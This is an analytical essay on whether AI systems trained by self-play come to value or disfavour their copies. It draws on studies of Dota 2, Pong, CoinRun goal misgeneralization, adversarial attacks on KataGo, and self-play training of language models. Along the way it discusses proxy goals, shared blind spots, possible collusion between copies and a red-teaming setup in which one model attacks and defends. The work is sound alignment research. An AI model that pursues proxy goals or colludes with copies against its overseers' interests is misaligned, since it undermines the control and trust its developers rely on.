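If a network failed to punish a weak copy, we couldn't conclude that it was sparing the copy, because even perfect play can leave a weak opponent unpunished. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy of throwing at random wins only a third of the time against an opponent that always throws rock, although throwing paper would win every time. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) points out that self-play can get stuck in an equilibrium, or in a cycle, that takes little intelligence to play, and that such policies are unlikely to generalize beyond self-play, even to matches against exploitable partners.

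Which habits survive depends heavily on whom the network plays. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, partly so that it would not forget how to counter strategies it no longer used. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, train several pairs of agents at once and match each agent with whichever opponent currently does best against it. They also study Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If the agent plays only its latest version, the policies oscillate because each side soon exploits any bias in the other. No habit lasts long in a game with two moves because the players keep trying both, whereas in a game as large as Dota 2 some moves always go untried.

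### A weight on the copy's reward

A positive opponent weight below 1 survives training for a simpler reason. In a constant-sum game, a player with such a weight ranks its options exactly as a selfish player does. No deviation from its preferred move earns more, so g is never above zero, however thoroughly the network explores. A player with a weight above 1 tries to lose, which training would quickly correct.

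Mistakes give training a weak, ambiguous influence on weights below 1. A noisy player with a positive weight makes more mistakes than an equally noisy selfish player because it has less at stake, so training pushes it to make fewer. If its weight is 0.5, lowering the weight to zero would achieve this, but so would halving its noise and leaving the weight alone. Both changes earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on which is easier to make in the network.

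By the same reasoning, constant-sum training also leaves spite in place. The reasoning does not explain where a positive weight would come from, but team games are one possible source. In OpenAI Five, each of a team's five heroes had its own replica of one network, so every player had four copies as allies. A setting called team spirit determined how far the allies shared their rewards. At a team spirit of 0.3, a point for one ally was worth about 0.08 of a point of the player's own. At 0.8 it was worth 0.44, and at 1 the two were worth the same. Training therefore rewarded copies for helping one another when they were on the same side. Between the teams the reward was zero-sum, because the developers subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's own. A network trained this way might treat a copy as an ally or an enemy depending on its side, and the training does not determine how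 it would treat a copy that is neither.

People can also play to win for reasons other than winning. In *Competition as Cooperation*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "striving play", in which players take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen calls winning a disposable end because these players really do try to win, but drop the goal when the game is over. A striving basketball player blocks shots like anyone else, and by doing so gives the opponent the contest they both came for. The two motives lead to different choices outside the match. Someone who cares about winning is happy to crush a much weaker boxer, whereas Nguyen thinks it better to stop such a match and find another game. Nguyen presents striving play as only one way of playing, and Hemmingsen (2020) rejects it as an account of how competition and cooperation fit together in sport. Still, it is a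 familiar case of a cooperative motive that produces hard competitive play, and a coach who saw only the results would have no reason to discourage it.

### Opposition built into search

In AlphaZero-style programs, the conflict between the players is part of how the program chooses a move. Such a program has a value network, which estimates how good a position is for the player whose turn it is. Boige and colleagues write the value of a position s as

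V(s) = max over moves a of [R(s, a) − γ·V(s′)],

where R(s, a) is any immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the position after the move, valued from the opponent's side. The minus sign makes whatever is good for the opponent equally bad for the player.

Reversing the sign of the opponent's value makes it hard for the program to have a goal that both players share. Suppose the value network adds 0.1 to any position with a long game ahead, and the player has two winning moves, one quick and one slow. The opponent's true value is −1 after either move, but the network estimates −1 after the quick move and −0.9 after the slow one. With the sign reversed and no discount, the player values the quick win at 1 and the slow one at 0.9, so it finishes the game. The network's bias toward long games has become a bias against them one move earlier. If the search looks another move ahead,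 the sign reverses again. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that errors in the value network may alternate in this way instead of building up.

Copies can still share habits despite the sign reversal. AlphaZero also has a policy network that suggests moves, and its search mostly examines moves that the network rates highly or that have already done well. The network then learns to imitate the search. If the network gives a move almost no chance, the search may never examine it, in which case training will not correct the neglect. AlphaZero makes this less likely by adding random noise to the suggestions at the start of each search, which is meant to keep its games varied.

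Designers can also remove the opposition between players' rewards. *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (2019) adapts AlphaZero to games with more than two players by giving each player its own score, instead of using one number whose sign flips between players. According to the paper, this relaxes the requirement that the game be zero-sum, so a position can be good for everyone.

Networks that produce moves directly, such as OpenAI Five and the language models that Liu and colleagues trained on tic-tac-toe and poker, have no sign reversal either. The opposition between their players comes entirely from the reward. If such a network developed a preference for long games, nothing in how it picks moves would reverse that preference, and only lost reward could remove it. A chess program playing to beat its copy is therefore only weak evidence that a language model that has learned chess does the same.

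### Is winning the goal a network would learn?

Since reward leaves several motives in place, much depends on which one a network would acquire first. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, propose that, other things being equal, networks are more likely to learn goals that are more consistently correlated with reward. This favours a plain goal of winning, because no goal is more consistently correlated with reward in a game that rewards only the result. Any substitute will sometimes lead to worse results. A liking for capturing queens, for example, will sometimes lead the network into a trap, and then g is positive and training pushes against it. A network that learns many games would also need a different substitute for each, while winning covers them all. A side goal that never affects play is an extra thing to represent, which counts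 against it because training methods tend to favour simpler networks.

The opposing argument is that many goals do equally well in training. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents earned reward for opening boxes, using one key per box. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting keys was always useful. When the researchers then provided more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys even though they no longer needed most of them. Ngo and colleagues also allow that a network may learn several goals at once, and that these may lead to different behaviour only in new situations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes a similar point about "kludges", collections of narrow goals that together produce the same behaviour in training as the single goal of getting reward.

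Indifference requires an opponent weight of exactly 0, but the existence of infinitely many other weights between 0 and 1 does not make it unlikely. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objects that counting arguments are invalid unless grounded in the neural network's prior, meaning the kinds of network that training tends to find before reward is taken into account. If networks with no term for the copy's reward are much easier to find than networks with one, most will be indifferent however many alternatives there are.

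The argument from simplicity seems stronger for play within the game than for what the network would do elsewhere, because "winning" can mean more than one thing. A network might learn to get as much as possible for itself (an opponent weight of 0) or to finish ahead of the other player (a weight of −1). The two goals always agree in a constant-sum game, and neither is obviously simpler. But outside such games, free points for the network's copy would have no value under the first goal and negative value under the second. Simplicity therefore counts against a goal of helping the copy, but it doesn't establish indifference.

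How simple a goal is also depends on what the network has already learned. Before self-play, a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, which includes many examples of fairness, friendship and good sportsmanship. It may therefore learn a goal like "play hard but be decent to the other player" as easily as "win". A randomly initialized agent trained only on the game has no such ideas, so a positive weight on its copy's reward would be more surprising in that agent.

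## Agents trained from scratch in games and mazes

Agents that learn a game from scratch are useful for studying motives, because everything they know comes from their training. In the oldest experiment described here, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) had two networks learn the video game Pong together, varied how much the reward set them against each other, and observed how their play changed. They reported it in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

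### Pong with a sliding reward

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. Tampuu and colleagues controlled each paddle with a deep Q-network, the kind DeepMind had recently used to learn Atari games from the screen image alone. The network estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

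The player that lost the ball got −1. The player that scored got ρ, a value between −1 and 1 that was fixed for each training run. At ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum. At ρ = −1 both players get −1 whenever the ball goes out, so their rewards are identical.

For any ρ, the reward is the sum of a contest and a shared penalty. In the contest, the scorer gains (1 + ρ)/2 and the other player loses the same amount. Both players also lose (1 − ρ)/2 whenever the ball goes out. At ρ = 0.5, for example, the scorer gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the other player gets −0.75 − 0.25 = −1. Lowering ρ therefore adds a known amount of a shared goal, longer rallies, to the reward, and the results give some idea of how such a goal shows in the players' behavior.

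| ρ | Contest stake | Shared cost | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
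| −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rally length is a poor guide to whether the players' interests are opposed. At ρ = −0.5, the penalty the players share is three times the amount they compete over, yet rallies are slightly shorter than in the zero-sum game. Rallies can be long because opponents have become good at returning the ball or because partners are both trying to keep it in play, so a count of six or seven hits per point fits either explanation. Rallies become unmistakably long only when the players have almost nothing left to compete over.

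In the longest rallies, both paddles sat at the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight back and forth. This position limited the effect of random actions, which made up at least 5% of the players' actions during training, because a random move at the edge can only push the paddle one way. The players reached this arrangement in only some rallies, so the spread around the average of 655 hits is 543.

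The delay before serving separates the cases better. After a point, the player that scored has to press "fire" to put the ball back in play. If it never chooses to, random actions restart the game after a little more than 400 frames on average. The networks served well before that when the reward for scoring, ρ, was positive, and essentially stopped choosing to serve when ρ was zero or negative. Serving takes no skill, so the delay mostly reflects whether the player expects to gain from another rally, and at ρ = 0 or below a new rally can never bring it a positive reward.

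Even so, a delay shows reluctance to play on, not goodwill. A selfish player at ρ = 0 has good reason to hold on to the ball. Two equally good players each lose (1 − ρ)/2 per point on average, so a player that estimated this correctly would have some reason to stall at any ρ below 1. Yet the networks at ρ = 0.75 served almost as quickly as the zero-sum pair. Tampuu and colleagues noticed that their networks were too optimistic. In the zero-sum game, the networks predicted future rewards of about 0.5 in most situations, although two equal players should expect about zero. Tampuu and colleagues suggested that more accurate estimates might have produced cooperation at higher values of ρ.

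The same setup could in principle reveal an opponent weight w, which multiplies the contest stake by 1 − w and the shared cost by 1 + w. At ρ = 1 there is no shared cost and at ρ = −1 there is no contest, so at either end the weight changes only the size of the stakes. In between, it also changes the player's incentives. With w = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, scoring is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and losing the ball is worth −1 + 0.25 = −0.75. A selfish player at ρ = 0 has the same incentives on a slightly larger scale, with 0 for scoring and −1 for losing the ball. The serving delays in the table are 148 frames at ρ = 0.5 and 408 at ρ = 0, a difference large enough to notice.

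The practical obstacle is that a Pong network can adjust to changed payoffs only through further training, and training on a game that isn't constant-sum would itself change the weight the network gives its copy's reward.

Another limit of the study is that the players were two separate networks with no shared weights, not copies. The ten random seeds behind each row are ten test games, so the reported spreads measure variation between games, not between training runs. This makes oddities such as the jump in wall bounces at ρ = 0.25 hard to interpret. Most importantly, the agents in the lower rows were rewarded for cooperating. The experiment shows how to recognize a shared goal once it exists, but it can't show that one would appear without such a reward.

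### Subtracting the enemy's reward in Dota 2

Four years later, OpenAI rewarded its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, for much more than winning, because a win comes only once in a game of about 45 minutes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent received 5 for a win, 6 for destroying one of the enemy's barracks, 0.006 for each unit of gold, and −1 for dying.

Without adjustment, these rewards would not be zero-sum. Both teams can collect gold by killing weak computer-controlled units, so two teams that avoided each other could both do well. The developers prevented this by subtracting the enemies' average reward from each hero's. If a hero gains 500 gold, its reward rises by 3 and each enemy's falls by 0.6, so the total stays at zero. If both teams gather equal amounts, the gains cancel and neither team gets a net reward from the gold.

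This guarantees that the two teams can't raise their combined reward, whatever they do, but it doesn't guarantee the same for every pair of heroes. Suppose one hero on each team gains 500 gold while the other eight heroes gain nothing. If heroes don't share rewards with their allies, each of the two receives 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, and each of the other eight receives −0.6. Two copies playing the heroes that gained gold would both benefit, while their teammates would lose reward.

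Sharing rewards among allies, through the team spirit setting, closes this gap only at the maximum:

| Team spirit | Reward to each of the two heroes that gain gold | Reward to each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | −0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.68 | −0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Team spirit in OpenAI Five rose from 0.3 to 1 during training, so for part of that time the reward was zero-sum between the teams but not between any two opposing heroes. When a game has more than two copies, a particular pair may be able to gain together even if the reward is zero-sum overall. There is no evidence that opposing heroes ever did this, and the developers do not report looking for it.

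The researchers tried to work out what the agent was planning, which they call often difficult. They added small networks that read the agent's internal state and predicted who would win, how each hero's wealth would rank within its team, and whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In a game against the world champions, the predictions that two heroes would help destroy a tower rose as they attacked it and fell back to zero when human players chased them off. The internal state evidently held information about the near future. But none of the predictions concerned how much the agent valued the other team's results, and no test gave a hero the chance to help or harm an enemy without any loss to itself.

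When the developers opened the system to the public, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although 3,140 of its wins were games the human side abandoned. It clearly did not need to face a copy to play hard, but this record doesn't show whether it would have spared a copy or gone out of its way to hurt one.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelled their reward on OpenAI Five's for a one-on-one version of the mobile game *Honor of Kings*, and also subtracted the opponent's reward. Each side has a single hero, so the reward is zero-sum between the two players. Their program won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches and beat professionals with each of five heroes. The evaluation covered win rates and match statistics such as kills and gold.

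A network trained on a reward with so many parts can learn to pursue many things besides winning, such as gold, kills or destroyed towers. In training, pursuing them usually goes along with winning. Researchers have used simpler games, in which they can deliberately separate two such goals, to see which one an agent pursues.

### Levels that cannot tell two goals apart

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on many computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they ran to the right-hand end and often left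 the coin behind. In training, agents would have earned the same reward whether they had learned to go right or to seek the coin.

How often an agent collects the coin can be misleading about its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. Like the 400-frame restart in Pong, the crude policy shows what happens when the agent takes no interest at all.

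Armstrong and colleagues also used a program to derive two candidate rewards from unrewarded play in the new levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose between them and the agent trained further, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The choice gave the agent a small amount of information that its original training could not have supplied.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training rewarded colour over shape, so this fairly consistent preference came from the kind of network and the way it learned.

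Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. The CoinRun agents had a policy that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the policy's training. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions touching the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the policy walked through it in all 114 cases and kept going right. So a game-playing agent's estimates of who is winning are not enough to show whether it values its copy's success.

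In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalized the idea behind this remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the unintended goal, or proxy, is also best for the intended one, so training in that level never discourages a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls well short on the intended goal.

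Their first theorem shows that rare distinguishing levels may not be enough to keep training from settling on a policy that pursues the proxy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops at a policy whose average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training could stop there. The theorem establishes only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which policy the network finds first.

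This happened often in experiments. A simulated mouse searched a maze for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner, so the proxy was "go to the corner". Under ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. A task with keys and chests needed a similar share. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, placing it off the dish in about 1% of levels was enough. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, this suggests that the share needed depends a good deal on the task.

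Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to make better use of rare levels, in which an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret for training. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between the best possible score and the policy's score. A mouse that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. Their second theorem shows that a policy that at least approximately minimizes its worst-case regret also does nearly as well as possible on the intended goal in any mixture of the levels the adversary can choose.

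The method helped but did not always work. When 1% of training levels were distinguishing, every regret-based version learned to find the cheese away from the corner, while ordinary training did not. The most capable version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score in each, succeeded at every tested share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. When that version had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests. If no training levels were distinguishing, the adversary had none to amplify unless its edits could create some.

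### Is constant-sum play such a set of levels?

In a constant-sum game, the same policies are optimal whether an agent puts a weight of 0 on its opponent's reward or any other weight below 1. If 0 is the intended goal and another such weight is the proxy, then chess, Go, poker and tic-tac-toe are all non-distinguishing levels. Adding a thousand more constant-sum games would leave the share of distinguishing levels at zero.

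Regret doesn't help here either. It measures how much of its own reward a player misses out on, and a skilled player with a weight of 0.5 misses out on none in any constant-sum game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce. In the gift game, a player can give up one point so that its copy gains three. That game is not constant-sum, so an adversary restricted to constant-sum levels can't produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say a different approach may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

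Shared goals are different, because a player that likes long games sometimes loses reward by prolonging them. In the earlier example, each extra round of a won game reduced expected reward by 0.002. Such a game is only barely distinguishing, and ordinary training may settle on a policy that stalls. But an adversary that looks for regret could pick chess endings in which a few wasted moves turn a win into a draw, so that stalling greatly reduces expected reward.

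*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a training method that could do this kind of search in two-player zero-sum games. It keeps a population of opponents, stores environments in which the learner has high regret against each one, and trains the learner on those pairings. This should help remove bad habits and side goals that lower the learner's payoff. It would not affect the opponent weight, because the games stay zero-sum.

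One reason to worry less about the comparison with CoinRun is that its proxy was easy to learn. The right-hand side is always in the same direction, while the coin has to be recognized on the screen. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to pick up proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. A wish for the copy to do well is neither simpler nor more frequently rewarded. In a constant-sum game it conflicts with nearly everything the network learns to do, so it would have to come from somewhere else.

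A wish for the opponent to do badly fits their description much better. In Dota 2, enemies lose health every few seconds during a fight, so a network gets far more practice at hurting enemies than at winning whole games. The goal of hurting the enemy is also easy to learn and goes along with reward. If an agent trained only on such games misgeneralizes as the CoinRun agents did, spite seems a more likely outcome than kindness. CoinRun therefore gives a good reason to doubt that a network will be indifferent to its copy, but not much reason to expect it to be fond of the copy.

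The maze results also suggest a remedy, which is to mix in a small share of games with other payoffs. Suppose some of the training games are gift games and the algorithm rewards each player only for its own points. A player that puts a weight above 1/3 on its copy's points accepts and loses a point, so training pushes it towards refusing. Games in which a player can give up points to make its copy lose some would work against spite in the same way. The figures of 1% to 10% come from mazes with mice and cheese, so they don't show what share would work here. The mixture would also no longer be constant-sum, and if the same two copies could make each other several offers in one game, selfish players might profit from trading favours.

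### Blind spots in Go programs

Self-play can also leave faults that no preference explains. The clearest case comes from Go, in which players surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

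There were good reasons to expect the attack on KataGo to fail. Go is zero-sum, so a network in self-play always faces an opponent trying to beat it, and easy tricks should have come up in training. Idealized self-play provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, and KataGo's training had used more than 15,000 GPU-days.

Wang and colleagues trained a second network against a frozen version of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the weights. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker tricked it into passing too early and losing on points. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained again.

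The second attacker exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, a setting the researchers estimated was already stronger than any human. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker was otherwise terrible at Go and lost to amateurs.

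For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. It lost because it misjudged the ring as safe, not because it tolerated the attack. The same error explains why its copies never exploited the weakness in self-play. The attack takes a long series of moves that look pointless, and a copy that also misjudges the ring estimates no gain from them, so it hardly ever tries.

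Neither copy attacked the other's rings, although a successful attack would usually have won the game. This is a real example of a shared habit, and an observer could mistake it for a truce.

Programs can share a weakness without sharing weights. The same attacker, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people used it against several more programs. All of these programs were trained in similar ways.

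KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which eventually won none of 50 games against a newer network that searched only 32 steps per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 steps per move, using a slightly different ring.

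Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

| Defence | What a newly trained attacker achieved |
|---|---|
| Self-play from hand-picked ring positions, as in KataGo's own training | Won 56% against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 search steps per move |
| Nine rounds of training the program and an attacker against each other | Won 81% against the final program at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096 |
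| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | Won 78% at 65,536 steps |

The attacker in the middle row had less than 5% of the defended program's training compute. An attacker from the nine rounds did better against deep search, winning 42% of its games at 65,536 steps. The defences made attacks harder, and defending against a fixed attack took few resources. But the programs failed to generalize from the rings they had seen to slightly different ones, which Tseng and colleagues say a human player can handle easily.

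The transformer experiment tested an explanation suggested by KataGo's developer. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small patches, so it might judge the safety of a group by a local rule that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly but had the same weakness, so the type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may give the network little reason to explore. They did not test this by training a program another way, and they allow that deep learning in general could be the cause.

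There are signs of similar trouble outside Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports on agents trained by self-play in small poker games and other environments, where an adversary could remove some of their available actions. Well-chosen removals hurt the agents more than random ones, and the gap widened with the size of the game, from 2.2 times in a poker variant with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. Here too, longer training did not help the agents recover. Unlike a clever opponent, though, this adversary changes the rules of the game.

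Several methods widen the range of opponents, for example by training a population of agents against one another's strategies. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both call these methods promising. More varied opponents would make it harder for copies to keep sharing a blind spot.

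## Language models trained against themselves

Unlike an agent that learns Go from scratch, a language model already has ideas about other players when self-play begins. Its developers usually want something other than a strong player, such as better reasoning or safer answers, so they train it on the games for a fairly short time. The question for these models is mostly how a short period of zero-sum play affects the dispositions they already have.

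### What zero-sum word games teach

Liu and colleagues designed SPIRAL to improve how models reason outside games by training them through self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. They tested the trained models on eight sets of exam-style questions, mostly mathematical. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, averaged 34.0% before self-play and 44.5% after it. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, and training the model instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2 points from self-play.

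To check what carried over from the games to mathematics, GPT-4.1 classified the written reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. So ways of thinking learned in a game can show up in unrelated work, and an attitude to the other player might spread in the same way.

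The model's written reasoning doesn't by itself show whether it is indifferent to its copy. In one example from Kuhn poker, the model holds the worst card and faces a bet. It works out that calling would lose 2 chips and folding would lose 1, and it folds without mentioning the opponent's chips. An indifferent player would reason this way, but a player that put a weight of 0.5 on its copy's chips would also fold, because it would value calling at −2 + 1 = −1 and folding at −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. In a zero-sum game, counting only one's own chips is a shortcut that gives the right answer for every weight below 1.

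SPIRAL also made the models better at games, although part of the gain probably came from learning the rules. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the average win rate rose from 18.7% to 59.5% over six games, three of which the model had not trained on. An instruction-tuned model with no self-play won 57.6%. At tic-tac-toe, the untrained model won 17.5% of its games and a player that moved at random won 24.5%, so the untrained model was probably losing many games through illegal moves.

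Against a version of itself from 16 training steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games early in training and 50.9% near the end. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that self-play keeps the challenge steady, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games.

### Matches that always end the same way

*Breaking the Impasse* found a case in which self-play did stall. The study used three conversation games. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In Negotiation, players trade five kinds of resource that each values differently, and the one with the more valuable inventory wins. In Two Dollar, they bargain over a sum of money under hidden constraints. All three games end in a draw if the players reach the turn limit.

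When *Breaking the Impasse* trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Negotiation by ordinary self-play, the training reward rose and the games grew longer, but the win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0, fell. The study also tracked match entropy, which is 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 when every match ends the same way. If 98% of matches are draws and the rest split evenly between wins and losses, match entropy is about 0.10. After a brief period of exploration, match entropy dropped close to zero and stayed there.

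Learning stops when every match ends the same way, because the algorithm credits a move with the seat's reward minus that seat's running average. If every match is a draw, each seat's reward and average are both 0, so no move gains or loses credit. The same happens if the first seat always wins, since its reward and average are both 1. Low entropy alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

Two copies that play longer and longer games without any change in the result look a little like Tampuu and colleagues' Pong agents, which kept rallies going indefinitely once their interests coincided. Several less interesting explanations also fit.

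One explanation for the longer games is that the model was learning to make legal moves. A badly formatted reply can end a game early, so games lengthen as such errors disappear. The rising reward also fits this explanation. In a zero-sum game, the rewards of the two seats always average zero, so if the curve covers both seats, something other than winning must have raised it, and training did include a separate reward for correct format. Such errors can persist after self-play. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one set of models on SPIRAL's three games and another on a large collection of new games, then tested both on variants that neither had seen. The model trained on SPIRAL's games lost a quarter of its matches on grid games by playing on an occupied square or writing too long a reply.

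Draws can also result from each player trying not to lose. Suppose a proposed trade would raise the value of the player's inventory by 3 and its copy's by 5. Both would end up with more, but the player would lose the match by accepting. Neither knows how much the other values the items, so a player that wants to win has good reason to refuse any trade it is unsure of. Two such players will keep refusing until the turn limit, and their games would look peaceful to an observer.

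Li and colleagues measured how often this happens in self-play generally. They had a language model write new zero-sum games, checked each one by having a second model implement the same rules independently, and ended up with 336 variants in 29 families. The table shows the share of games that ended in a draw during the first 20 and the last 20 of 200 training steps.

| Model | SPIRAL's three games | The larger collection |
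|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1% → 25.0% | 7.4% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5% → 30.7% | 4.3% → 14.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12.7% → 29.4% | 3.6% → 11.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 9.9% → 30.7% | 2.7% → 11.1% |

Their explanation is that a model learns to play a small, fixed set of games to a draw. Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. If the three games came up equally often, drawing every game of tic-tac-toe would by itself give a draw rate of 33%, close to what three of the four models reached. The rates are lower in the larger collection partly because Li and colleagues included a game only if at least a quarter of matches between two reference programs had a winner. They also estimated each seat's average differently on those games, but the estimator from SPIRAL gave similar final rates there, between 10.8% and 15.2%.

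Draws account for the long games and the low entropy. The falling win rate against Gemini-2.0 looks more like the result of a habit the copies share. A model that meets only its copy learns what works against that copy, and it never learns in training that other opponents play differently. SPIRAL also shows how easily two copies can decline together. When Liu and colleagues stopped correcting for each seat's average, the models gave up reasoning before they moved, and their written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none. Noise in the updates caused this, though it might look as if the copies had agreed to make less effort.

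The copies in Negotiation could still have shared the goal of prolonging the game. Once every match is a draw, delay doesn't lower the reward, so training would discourage it even less than it discouraged stalling in a won game. A researcher could test this by putting the trained model in a position where it can win immediately. A model that only wants to avoid losing would take the win, while one that wants a long game might not.

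The remedy in *Breaking the Impasse* can make the two seats' rewards no longer add up to a constant. It compares a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of each seat's reward. If the two agree and the match entropy is low, the algorithm gives the usual outcome less weight and rare outcomes more. Suppose that matches are almost always drawn and that each seat's fast average has ranged between −0.3 and 0.3. At full strength, the method subtracts 0.3 from each seat's reward for a draw, so both get −0.3. In a match with a winner, it adds 0.3 to each seat's reward, so the winner gets 1.3 and the loser −0.7. The adjusted rewards add up to −0.6 after a draw and 0.6 after a decisive match.

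So while the remedy is active, training is no longer constant-sum, and the copies share an incentive to reach a decisive result, whoever wins. That may be harmless, and the remedy worked. The 4B model trained with it won an average of 32.4% of Negotiation games against three strong opponents, compared with 16.8% for SPIRAL's method and 1.0% for the untrained model. But a developer who relied on zero-sum reward to keep copies from having common interests would have to check both the rules of the game and any training adjustments like this one.

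GAMESMITH's results also suggest that self-play may account for little of a model's character. Before any reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues trained their models to imitate games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played against itself. This raised the 4B model's average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then added 2.4 points. If attitudes follow the same pattern as skills, the 4B model's attitude to another player would come mostly from its original training and from imitating the larger model.

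### One network as attacker and defender

Zero-sum self-play is also used in safety training. Developers try to get harmful answers out of a model, which they call red-teaming, and then train the model to resist. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two steps in a system called Self-RedTeam. One network plays both an attacker, which rewrites a given request, and a defender, which replies to the rewritten version. A separate classifier judges whether the request and the reply are harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender is rewarded for replying safely, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

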